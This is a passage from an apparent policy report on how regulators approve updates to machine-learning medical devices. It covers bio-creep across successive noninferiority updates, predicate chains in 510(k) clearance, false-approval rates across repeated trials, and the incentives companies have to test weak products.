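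Canada has gone further than Britain in putting them into practice. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets a company include a plan in its licence application and then make the authorised changes without applying for an amendment each time. Britain's 2002 regulations have no equivalent of section 515C, though the MHRA has said it intends to introduce such plans as part of its wider reforms. A company that sells the same software in all three countries may therefore be able to release an update in the United States and Canada but still need a separate assessment in Britain.

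## How a series of acceptable updates can lower performance

A change control plan can allow small losses in performance, which may add up to a large loss over several updates. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Once a disease has an effective drug, giving patients a placebo can be unethical, so companies often run noninferiority trials against the existing drug. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior drug can become the comparator for the next generation of trials, and how effectiveness can fall over time as this repeats.

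Suppose drug A cures 20 more patients per 100 than a placebo. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of noninferiority trials, reports that US and European guidelines typically aim to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. A new drug B may then cure up to 10 fewer patients per 100 than A. If the next company tests drug C against B with the same 10-point margin, C could be no better than a placebo, even though B and C each stayed within the margin. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on placebo-controlled data, so that the whole chain has a fixed reference point.

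Poorly run trials make bio-creep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring noninferiority can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. This happens because switching makes the groups more alike. A trial comparing two versions of a stroke alert would have a similar problem if doctors ignored the alerts, since both versions would then lead to the same care.

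The concern also applies to devices. A review of heart trials, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, found that trials comparing stents or valves from different manufacturers often had relative margins above 1.5. With a margin of 1.5, a new product can be accepted even if its rate of bad outcomes is up to one and a half times the old one's. Companies have a reason to choose wide margins, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients they need.

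### Worse on both measures after two updates

Requiring every update to improve something does not prevent bio-creep. In their 2019 paper, Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is noninferior on every measure and superior on at least one. Suppose a detector starts with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the noninferiority margin is 5 points on each. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25 points, and the developer alternates which one falls. Every update is acceptable, but after every two updates both measures are 1.25 points lower.

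| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80% |
| Update 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Update 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the one before it, but update 2 is already worse than the original on both measures. Every further pair of updates lowers each measure by another 1.25 points.

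A company could unintentionally lower performance through a series of acceptable updates by dropping an expensive input, switching to a simpler model that is easier to explain, or repeatedly overfitting its training data.

### Six policies for approving updates

Feng and colleagues asked which automatic policy for approving updates would prevent this without blocking good ones. They compared six.

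| Policy | Updates it approves |
|---|---|
| Never update | None |
| Approve everything | All |
| Compare with latest | Those acceptable compared with the version now in use |
| Compare with original | Those acceptable compared with the first version |
| Limit bad approvals | Those acceptable compared with every version approved so far, with a cap on the expected number of errors |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | The same, but the cap rises when a version proves clearly better |

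Under the last two policies, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Bio-creep therefore counts as an error, and update 2 in the example would be a bad approval even though it is acceptable compared with update 1. The expected bad approval count is the average number of these errors within a window, such as the last 15 updates. If it is at most 0.2, the chance of any bad approval in that window is at most 20%.

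The policy that limits this count works as follows:

1. Each proposed version gets a share of the 20% allowance. With 15 updates in the window and equal shares, each gets 1.3%.
2. The company tests the version against the original, then against each later approved version in order. Every test uses the full 1.3%, and testing stops at the first failure.
3. If the version has not passed, the company can look again as new patients arrive, up to a fixed number of times. An alpha-spending function divides the 1.3% among these looks. If another version gains approval in the meantime, the waiting version must be acceptable compared with that one too.
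4. When a test is old enough to leave the window, its 1.3% becomes available for a new version.

Testing against many older versions uses no extra alpha, because a bad version gains approval only if it passes every comparison. That includes the first one it should fail, which it has at most a 1.3% chance of passing.

Statisticians call this spending and regaining of the error allowance alpha-investing. The 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues describes a method for reused test sets in which a company regains allowance only when a version passes. Here the company regains it over time, whether or not the version passed, but has to test on data from new patients.

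The sixth policy also allows more bad approvals when a product is shown to improve. A version counts as a "benchmark" if tests show that it is superior to the previous benchmark, and the policy limits the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2, one new benchmark in the window raises the allowance for bad approvals from 20% to 40%. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals because a company could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable compared with each other.

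### How the policies performed

The simulations measured sensitivity and specificity, with a 5-point margin on each. The two simple comparison policies used a 5% significance level, and the error-controlled policies had a limit of 20% over a window of 15. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times.

In one simulation, the developer followed the alternating pattern above for 200 rounds. In another, versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between worsening for ten rounds and improving for ten.

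| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Compare with latest | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit the ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Under steady decline, the policy that compared each update only with the latest version approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from about 79% to 72%, and specificity fell by nearly as much. The error-controlled policies approved about one update and ended with sensitivity near 78%.

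Comparing updates only with the original worked well in that simulation but failed in the other. After the early improvement, almost any version was better than the weak original, so the policy approved about 42 updates, including many that made the device worse. In its worst window, it averaged 6.3 bad approvals. Comparing with the latest version did slightly better than the error-controlled policies in this simulation, so bio-creep is mainly a danger when a developer keeps proposing slightly worse versions.

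Error control delays good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained a model as data accumulated over 40 rounds. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%. But averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 82.5% for the policy that limited bad approvals, 84% for the one that compared each update with the latest version, and 92.2% for the one that approved everything. Error control therefore lowers average sensitivity when a developer is reliable and doesn't need it, but nobody knows in advance which developers are reliable.

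### Why the protection cannot last indefinitely

The limit applies to each window separately. Over ten years of monthly updates, a company would run 120 tests, each with up to a 1.3% chance of a bad approval, so the expected number of bad approvals could reach 1.6.

An unlimited window would protect the device for its whole life, but the company would never regain any alpha. It would have to divide the 20% among an endless series of updates, perhaps with shares proportional to 1/n² for the nth update. The tenth update would then get 0.12% and the hundredth 0.0012%. An update with an 80% chance of passing at the 1.3% level would have a 51% chance as the tenth update and a 12% chance as the hundredth. Eventually, the company could hardly get any improvement approved, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

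The guarantee also assumes that the patients and the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested this with versions whose accuracy rose and fell in waves. Each proposed version was worse on average than the one in use. As long as all versions rose and fell together, their ranking stayed the same and errors remained under control. But when the waves were out of step, a bad version could look better while the existing one was doing poorly. Something similar might happen if one version of a sepsis alarm worked better in flu season and another in summer.

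With the ranking changing in this way, the policy that limits bad approvals ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for never updating. The size of this gap depends on where in the wave the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole period, the policy still did slightly worse, at 69% compared with 71%.

Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either error-controlled policy. They also suggest that a fully automatic policy may be the wrong goal. Experts could instead review the device thoroughly every couple of years and use the policy for updates in between. These reviews would limit how long undetected errors could build up, and the policy would not have to control error forever.

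### Learning which policy to use

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) drops the assumption that the patient population stays the same. Its method runs several approval policies side by side and gives more weight to those that have performed well. After each round, it multiplies each policy's weight by e^(−λL), where L is the average loss (a measure of prediction error) of the software the policy chose, and λ sets how quickly the weights change.

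In Feng's simulations, λ was about 1.6. If two policies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.1 each round, the ratio of the worse policy's weight to the better one's is multiplied by e^(−0.32), or about 0.73, every round. After ten rounds, the worse policy has about 4% of the better one's weight.

The software can also decline to make a prediction, which carries a fixed penalty. One of the policies always declines, so the method can fall back on it if every update is bad. Feng uses this to prove that the average loss stays below the penalty for declining plus a margin, provided the patient population does not change too much between rounds.

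Feng simulated four situations, each with 50 rounds and 75 patients per round. Repeated hypothesis tests worked well when the patient population stayed the same but badly when it changed just after each approval. The reverse was true of a method designed for constant change. The learning method, which chose among 12 policies, did at least as well as the best fixed policy in all four situations.

Its advantage was less clear with real hospital records. Feng simulated a developer who retrained a model every quarter to predict deaths in hospital, using data on intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while the learning method and repeated tests both had about 0.08. Feng considers approving everything too risky in practice, because it worked only because the updates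 happened to be good.

The guarantee is also loose. In the simulations, the loss assigned to declining equalled the original model's loss and the margin was 60% of that, so average loss could reach 1.6 times the original's without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee limits average loss but not the number of false approvals. Because the method often uses a weighted mixture of versions, a company might also struggle to tell doctors which version they have.

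### What the FDA's two comparisons miss

Requiring each update to pass both of the FDA's comparisons, one with the original device and one with the last modified version, combines two of the simple policies and avoids the worst result of each. But updates that slowly lower performance after an improvement can still pass.

Suppose the intensive care alarm starts at 90% sensitivity, the margin is 3 points, and every update reduces false alarms.

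| Version | Sensitivity | Change from original | Change from latest | Change from best earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 96% | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Update 2 | 94% | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| Update 3 | 92% | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Update 4 | 90% | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Update 5 | 88% | −2 | −2 | −8 |

Update 5 is within the margin of both the original and update 4, but it is 8 points worse than update 1. A rule that compares each update with every earlier approved version would reject update 3.

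*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates such decisions and was tested on two models not meant for clinical use. One model outlines brain tumours on scans, and its score measures how well the outline matches an expert's. The reference model scored 0.726, and the system rejected any update that scored below 0.676 or below the last released version. The seventh update scored 0.742 and was good enough for release. The next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, so the system rejected them all, though all five would have passed if the fixed minimum of 0.676 had been the only test.

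That rule may be too strict. It allows no drop from the latest version's score and uses no statistical test, so a version that scores well by luck makes it harder for every later one to pass. Scores varied widely between patients (standard deviation about 0.31), so a difference of 0.02 may mean little.

The rules for the other model, which predicts sepsis, included a comparison with a fixed reference but not with the latest release. The system conditionally approved a version with 80.9% sensitivity, and two rounds later it approved one with 69.7%. Specificity rose from 88.1% to 95.6%, but a hospital that installed the later version would have missed many more sepsis cases. Afdideh and colleagues designed the data in these rounds to trigger particular decisions, so the example shows a gap in the rules but not how often such drops would happen.

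China's regulator uses a different reference point, comparing updates based on new training data with the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026). The comparison therefore includes all the small losses since that registration, but each new registration resets the reference point.

### Chains of predicates

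Bio-creep can also happen across companies, even if nobody updates a device after release. On the 510(k) route, device B can use device A as its predicate, device C can then use B, and so on. If reviewers accept a small loss each time, the last device may be much worse than the first. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai and Mordaunt, 2021) notes that such chains quickly make it hard to work out how a company showed that its device was equivalent.

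The technology can also change along a chain of predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, argues that small differences between successive predicates have allowed entirely new devices onto the market without going through the stricter premarket approval process. It also argues that some of this "predicate creep" is necessary because companies could not otherwise introduce improvements through 510(k).

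*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. The software's task often changed from one device to the next in a chain of predicates, especially in radiology, which the study describes as a safety concern. For example, a chain might begin with a program that displays scans, continue with one that measures lung nodules and end with one that flags suspicious nodules. The display program's record would provide almost no evidence about whether the last program finds cancer.

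The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. This gives little reassurance about gradual loss of accuracy, which rarely produces a single failure that would lead to a recall.

More recent devices have mostly used young predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 159 of them through 510(k). The median predicate was 2.2 years old. Of the 141 different predicates, 91 used AI and only 14 served more than one device that year.

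At one new device every 2.2 years, a chain would gain four devices in about nine years. If each were 3 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 78%. This is a hypothetical worst case, and neither study measured whether accuracy fell along the chains.

Public records would rarely let anyone check whether a device is less accurate than its predicate. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity in only 29% of the device summaries. If a device and its predicate each had an independent 29% chance of reporting both figures, fewer than 10% of pairs could be compared. Even then, the two companies would probably have tested on different patients, so a gap of 3 points could arise because one company's cases were easier. The evidence therefore supports concern about changes in task much more than any claim about falling accuracy.

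Defenders of the 510(k) system can reply that reviewers judge equivalence on much more than one number. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines the device's classification and special controls, and that an application can include clinical, laboratory, software and cybersecurity testing. Special controls may be the best protection against bio-creep because they apply to every later device of the same type, whichever predicate the company chooses. A special control that required at least 80% sensitivity would stop the decline at that point, but one that only required the company to measure sensitivity would leave the decision to the reviewer.

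Checking more measures does not solve the problem if each version is still compared only with the one before it. The simulated detector lost both sensitivity and specificity while passing a test of both at every update. The FDA could ask companies to compare their devices with an early device in the chain as well as the immediate predicate, but this would make sense only where the task had stayed the same. The surgical robot study notes calls for a comprehensive public database of predicate relationships, which would help reviewers find where in a chain the task had changed.

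## False approvals across a whole development programme

The error rates in the earlier sections are the chance that an inadequate product would pass a test. Someone deciding whether to use an approved product needs to know the chance that the product is inadequate. That chance also depends on what share of the products that companies test are adequate, and on how many times they test each one.

### From an error rate to a share of approvals

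Let p be the fraction of tested products that meet the standard. Of all the products tested, a fraction power × p meet the standard and pass, while α(1 − p) pass without meeting it. The share of approvals that are false is therefore

α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + power × p]

Suppose companies test 1,000 products, of which 300 work, and each gets one trial with a type I error rate of 2.5% and 90% power. On average, 270 of the working products pass, and so do 17.5 of the 700 that do not work. About 6% of the products that pass (17.5/287.5) are therefore ineffective.

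If a company can run up to five independent trials and needs only one success, a useless product passes with probability 1 − 0.975⁵, or 11.9%. Nearly all 300 good products pass, but so do about 83 useless ones, and the share of approvals that are false rises to 22%. If the company must instead run two trials and succeed in both, 243 good products and fewer than one useless product pass, so that share is about 0.2%.

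| Fraction of candidates that work | One trial | One success in up to five trials | Two successes in two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 52% | 0.7% |

The calculation treats every product as either useless or exactly as good as the company hoped, though many fall in between. It also assumes that the regulator looks only at whether the test succeeded, and that a company whose product fails uses every attempt it has.

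The risk of false approval also depends on whether the trials are independent. If the results of the five trials have a correlation of 0.5, a useless product's chance of at least one success falls from 12% to 9%, and the false share falls from 22% to 18%. Correlation has the opposite effect when both of two trials must succeed. At the same correlation, a useless product passes both about 0.46% of the time instead of 0.06%, and the false share rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. A second study of a stroke detector therefore adds much less evidence if it uses the same archive of scans as the first.

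### Which attempts the regulator sees

Suppose a product passes on its third attempt, after failing twice on separate groups of patients. If each trial has 90% power and a 2.5% false positive rate, a product that works would have this record 0.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), and a useless one would have it 2.4% of the time (0.975 × 0.975 × 0.025). If 30% of candidates work, the chance that this one works is 14%. A reviewer who knew only about the third trial would put it at 94%.

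Failed trials are weaker evidence against a product if they were small. If each trial has 40% power, the chance that the product works is 87% after a single success and 72% after two failures and a success. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the number and size of the failed trials.

A rival company's failed trial can be just as informative. Suppose two companies test drugs that act on the same target, and either both drugs work or neither does. If each trial has 90% power, and one succeeds while the other fails, the chance that the drugs work is 61%. The FDA would know about both results if both companies applied, but a company may give up after a failure and never apply.

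The FDA usually knows about failed drug trials in the United States because companies need its permission to start a trial. A company usually needs no such permission to run its software on stored scans. US registration law covers most controlled drug trials after Phase 1, but for devices it mainly covers prospective trials that compare health outcomes. It therefore leaves out standalone accuracy tests, which helps explain why Abulibdeh and colleagues found so few registered trials of AI devices.

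Abandoned versions of a product are the hardest attempts to detect, because the FDA's disclosure rules do not specifically mention earlier versions that failed on the same test set.

### How many candidates work

Nobody can observe p directly, but success rates give a rough idea of it for drugs. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, estimated that about 14% of drug programmes entering Phase 1 and 59% of those entering Phase 3 reach approval. If each Phase 3 programme consisted of one trial with 90% power, a 59% success rate would imply that about 65% of the drugs worked and about 1.5% of approvals were false. For cancer drugs, the success rate from Phase 3 was about 36%, which would imply that 38% of the drugs worked and about 4% of approvals were false.

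These estimates are loose because companies also abandon drugs over side effects or poor sales prospects, and real trials often have less power than planned. But the estimates suggest that a p of 30% is too low for the average drug in Phase 3, because earlier trials have already removed many of the useless ones.

The best-known evidence on selective reporting comes from antidepressant trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with the published literature. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in a form that suggested a positive result. The trials supported drugs approved between 1987 and 2004, before Congress expanded the registration and reporting rules in 2007.

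The FDA had the results of all 74 trials, so selective publication misled doctors far more than it misled the agency. About half the trials of these approved drugs had failed, so some companies had needed more than two trials to get two successes. The usual calculation understates the risk of a false approval in such cases because it assumes that only two trials were run. A useless drug has a 0.06% chance of succeeding in two trials out of two, but a 0.6% chance of succeeding in at least two out of five.

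No comparable estimate of p seems to exist for AI devices. Companies rarely publish the tests that ended a product's development, and the FDA's public list contains only products that passed. Many AI devices also have no equivalent of the early trials that filter out weak drugs, although a careful developer can do much of that filtering with tuning data.

### One pivotal trial or two

Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and the practice was common well before the agency made it the default. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

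Prasad and Makary argue that changing the default will still matter, because companies have been unsure when the FDA would accept a single trial. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. They point out that a second trial gives little protection if both trials use a poor comparison treatment or a dubious endpoint, which is an example of correlated errors. The FDA may still ask for two trials if the drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome measured is short-term or indirect, or the first trial has a serious weakness.

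Critics objected as much to how the two officials announced the change as to the change itself. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug centre, said he left partly because of the policy and its announcement. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data lay behind the decision and whether anyone had consulted companies, patients or the agency's own drug reviewers. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was less worried about the principle because more than half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence, but he wanted more detail than a journal article could give.

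The FDA supplied some of that detail in June in a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It describes two ways to rely on one trial. A company can combine an adequate trial with a strong source of confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with evidence from early-phase studies. The agency also removed the 2019 draft's passage about one trial being equivalent to two, so even a very large trial now needs confirmatory evidence.

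The guidance was still a draft in December 2026, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, and both officials had left their posts. European regulators have accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but only if the result is "exceptionally compelling" and the statistical evidence is considerably stronger than a p-value of 0.05. In September 2026, leaders of the European Medicines Agency opposed making a single trial a "rigid, default position".

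Much of the dispute depends on how strong the confirmatory evidence is. A successful trial is 36 times as likely for a drug that works as for a useless one (0.9/0.025), so it multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36. To replace a second trial fully, the confirmatory evidence would have to do the same. Suppose the drug changes a blood marker, as do 90% of effective drugs and 30% of ineffective ones. That finding multiplies the odds by only 3, which reduces the false share from 6.1% to 2.1%, whereas a second successful trial would reduce it to 0.2%.

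The same evidence also can't be counted twice. If a company chose the drug for Phase 3 because of the blood marker, the marker already helps explain why 30% of candidates work instead of 10%. Later trials also often fail to confirm promising early evidence. In a 2017 report, the FDA described 22 products whose Phase 3 trials did not confirm what Phase 2 trials had suggested about their effectiveness or safety.

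A stricter threshold for the single trial would help more. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of drugs approved on one pivotal trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases. Every trial had a p-value below 0.005. If that remained the threshold and trials kept 90% power, about 0.6% of approvals would be false, compared with 6% at the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

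Requiring two trials to both succeed at the 2.5% level gives a type I error rate of 0.0625% and, if each has 90% power, a combined power of 81%. A single large trial could achieve the same error rate and power with about 20% fewer patients in total. However, a second trial run by different investigators at different hospitals might expose a mistake in the first.

### Setting alpha by the harm of each mistake

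Requiring a second successful trial also keeps some effective products from patients. In the example with 1,000 candidates, it prevents about 17 false approvals but blocks 27 more products that work. In a German drug bulletin article about the FDA's change, Wiedemann (2026) describes the general problem as a choice between delaying urgently needed treatments and exposing patients to ineffective or harmful ones.

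Some economists and statisticians want regulators to make this choice explicitly. If a false approval does harm A and a false rejection does harm R, the expected harm per candidate is

α(1 − p)A + (1 − power)pR

Lowering α reduces the first term, but in a trial of fixed size it also lowers power, which increases the second term. The best threshold minimises the total. The results below are for a trial designed to have 90% power at the 2.5% level, with p at 30%.

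| Which mistake is worse | Best alpha | Power | False share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection, by 10 times | 12% | 98% | 22% |
| Equally bad | 3.0% | 91% | 7% |
| False approval, by 10 times | 0.5% | 74% | 1.5% |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied a fuller version of this method to 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, using data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harms. The best alpha was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. An earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver. This fuller method also sets the size of the trial. It counts the harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial, and it gives larger trials when more people will eventually depend on the result.

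For a medical device, the best alpha was much closer to convention. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that asked people with heart failure which risks they would accept for longer life or better physical function. For a hypothetical trial with 600 patients per group, the best alpha was 3.2%, with 83.2% power. It could fall below 2.5% for a riskier device or for patients less willing to take risks. Three co-authors worked at the FDA's device centre, and device manufacturers helped fund the work.

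The method shows the reasons for a threshold, but someone still has to decide how harmful each type of error is. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that a referee raised this problem. A patient dying of cancer, a healthy taxpayer and a drug company would choose different ratios between the two harms. For software, the ratio also depends on how a hospital uses the product. A false alarm from a stroke alert takes a few minutes of a specialist's time, while the same error in a program that decides on treatment could injure someone.

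Bates and colleagues object that the calculation takes p as given. If a looser threshold makes it profitable to test weaker candidates, p falls. In the first row of the table, the false share is 22% when 30% of candidates work. If the 12% threshold attracted enough weak candidates to reduce p to 10%, the false share would be 53%.

### When testing a useless product pays

Bates and colleagues treat approval as a game between a regulator and a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings $100 million in profit, a company that knows its drug is useless would expect to earn only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the expected earnings rise to $50 million, and running the trial is profitable on average. If companies then tested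 20 useless drugs for every effective one, with 80% power, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

A company gains from testing a useless product whenever alpha times the profit exceeds the cost of the trial. The next table assumes a total cost of $50 million. Bates and colleagues calculated every row except the third, which uses the same formula for a single trial at the ordinary threshold.

| Requirement for approval | Chance that a useless drug passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1bn | If worth $10bn | If worth $100bn |
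|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | $13m |
| One trial, p-value below 0.01 | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | $450m |
| One trial, p-value below 0.05 | 2.5% | −$25m | $200m | $2.45bn |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | $444m | $4.9bn |

The standard in the last row is looser than the FDA's usual practice. Bates and colleagues include it partly because the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial.

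Trial costs are uncertain, with published estimates ranging from a median of $20 million in direct costs for one Phase 3 trial to an average of $255 million for a drug's whole Phase 3 programme. Aleksey Tetenov concluded in an earlier analysis that even a 15% error rate would deter companies from putting forward useless drugs in the average case, whereas Bates and colleagues focus on cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. They also acknowledge that lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation discourage bluffing.

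Few companies know that their drug is useless, but the argument also applies to a company that is merely unsure. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 5% chance of working, a single trial costs $50 million, and approval is worth $1 billion. With a 2.5% type I error rate and 90% power, the drug has a 6.9% chance of passing, so the company can expect to gain about $19 million. It would expect to lose $25 million on a drug it knew to be useless. If every company tested drugs like this one, about 35% of approvals would be false, even if no company were dishonest.

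By the same logic, modest profits can reassure a regulator. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) examines what a company's willingness to pay for a trial reveals about its private beliefs. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, a company that cares only about average profit will run the trial only if it thinks its drug has at least a 20% chance of working. If companies judge their drugs accurately, at most 10% of approvals would then be false.

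Prasad and Makary expect "a surge in drug development" after the FDA's change. Halving the number of trials makes both good and bad drugs cheaper to develop and gives bad drugs a better chance of passing. The surge could therefore include a larger proportion of weak candidates unless the confirmatory evidence screens them out.

Bates and colleagues propose limiting a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. The company could earn at most the cost of its trial multiplied by its e-value, the betting score from the section on anytime-valid tests. A useless product's e-value averages at most 1, so the company can't expect to make money from it. Bates and colleagues prove that no other kind of scheme gives this protection. They also prove that a company with a good product would choose an ordinary test with alpha equal to the trial's cost divided by the possible profit. For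 a $50 million trial, alpha would be 5% for a $1 billion drug and 0.5% for a $10 billion one.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to trials that the company can stop at any time. For example, a company that spends $50 million might gain the right to earn $100 million when its running e-value first reaches 5, and another $1.2 billion when it reaches 40. A useless drug has at most a 1 in 5 chance of reaching the first level and a 1 in 40 chance of reaching the second. The expected payments are therefore at most $20 million and $30 million, which add up to the $50 million the company spent.

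The FDA does not limit profits, so it couldn't apply either scheme directly. It could get part of the effect by authorising a product for a small group of patients first and widening the authorisation as evidence accumulates, although a company can make up for a small market by charging a high price.

### When another attempt costs almost nothing

The amounts are smaller for software, but the potential profit can be much larger relative to the cost. Suppose it costs $200,000 to collect and label a set of stroke scans, and clearance is worth $20 million. A detector exactly at the 80% line has a 2.5% chance of passing, which is worth $500,000 on average, so the company gains an average of $300,000 by trying. If it could keep buying fresh scans until the detector passed, it would need 40 attempts on average, costing $8 million and leaving a profit of $12 million. A drug company following the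 same strategy with $50 million trials would spend $2 billion on average and take many years.

Testing a second version on the same scans costs almost nothing. The highest acceptable alpha for a test is its cost divided by the profit, so no fixed alpha for each test can remove the incentive to try again. The regulator would have to limit the total chance of a false success across all attempts. Here the whole programme costs $200,000, so that chance would have to stay below 1%.

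Two things limit this risk. Extra attempts rarely help very poor software, since a detector with 75% sensitivity passes the test in the first section only about once in 10,000 independent tries. More experiments also produce better products. A developer who compares 50 versions on tuning data and sends only the best to a fresh final test has increased p without increasing alpha. The danger comes from repeated attempts at the final test, especially if the developer learns from each failure, as the section on reused test sets described.

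### Counting and limiting attempts

A registry could let reviewers see every attempt at the final test. Before testing a version, the company would file the passing score and a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would then add the result, whether or not the version passed. A reviewer could see that a detector passed on its third attempt and adjust the required evidence.

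Companies would object that their failures are trade secrets, so the regulator could keep the entries confidential. Enforcement is a more serious problem. Even for drug trials, where US law requires results to be posted within a year, Kaplan found that the average delay was longer. A company that holds its own test cases can also try its product on them in secret and register only the version it expects to pass. Reviewers might also treat every failure as strong evidence against a product, which would penalise companies for honest tests that were too small to succeed.

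An error budget would limit attempts instead of just counting them. If a product's total budget of 2.5% were split equally among five attempts, each could use 0.5%. With p at 30%, at most about 5.5% of approvals would be false, compared with 22% for five attempts at the full 2.5%. To keep 90% power, each test would need about 42% more patients, a modest increase for software that runs on stored scans but a large one for a drug trial.

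The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one product. A company that had used up its budget could try to get a new one by renaming the software, retraining it from scratch or moving it to a subsidiary. A lifetime budget would also eventually lead to the alpha-death described in the previous section. Repeated attempts at a first authorisation would be a sensible place to start, because the number of tests is small and the company has a clear reason to want another attempt.

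The third option is for an independent organisation, rather than the company, to hold the deciding cases, run the submitted software on them and report only whether it passed. This would prevent the company from secretly testing its software on those cases beforehand and would produce an accurate count of attempts. Part of the infrastructure exists in the United States, where the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a publicly funded collection of scans, holds back some of its images for independent testing.

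A shared test set has its own risks. If its cases are too easy, every company's software will look better than it is. Its scans would also become outdated as hospitals bought new equipment, and a product for a rare disease might need cases that nobody has collected. Companies would have to trust an outsider with their software, and if they could choose among several testing organisations, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient. The approach therefore suits common tasks such as reading mammograms or detecting strokes, where many companies make similar products and a regulator could justify paying for a large, regularly renewed test set.

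## Testing generative AI devices

A stroke detector either raises an alert or doesn't, so its developer can count how often it is right. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. A device built on it might talk to a patient about insulin or draft a radiology report, and its output is much harder to score.

Patients can type anything, so nobody can list the possible inputs or draw a representative sample of them before the product is in use. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different advice even if the company has changed nothing. There is often no single correct answer, since two good doctors may recommend different treatments. One conversation can also involve several tasks, such as taking a history, calculating a dose and noticing an emergency, and the device may be good at only some of them.

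### The FDA's discussion paper

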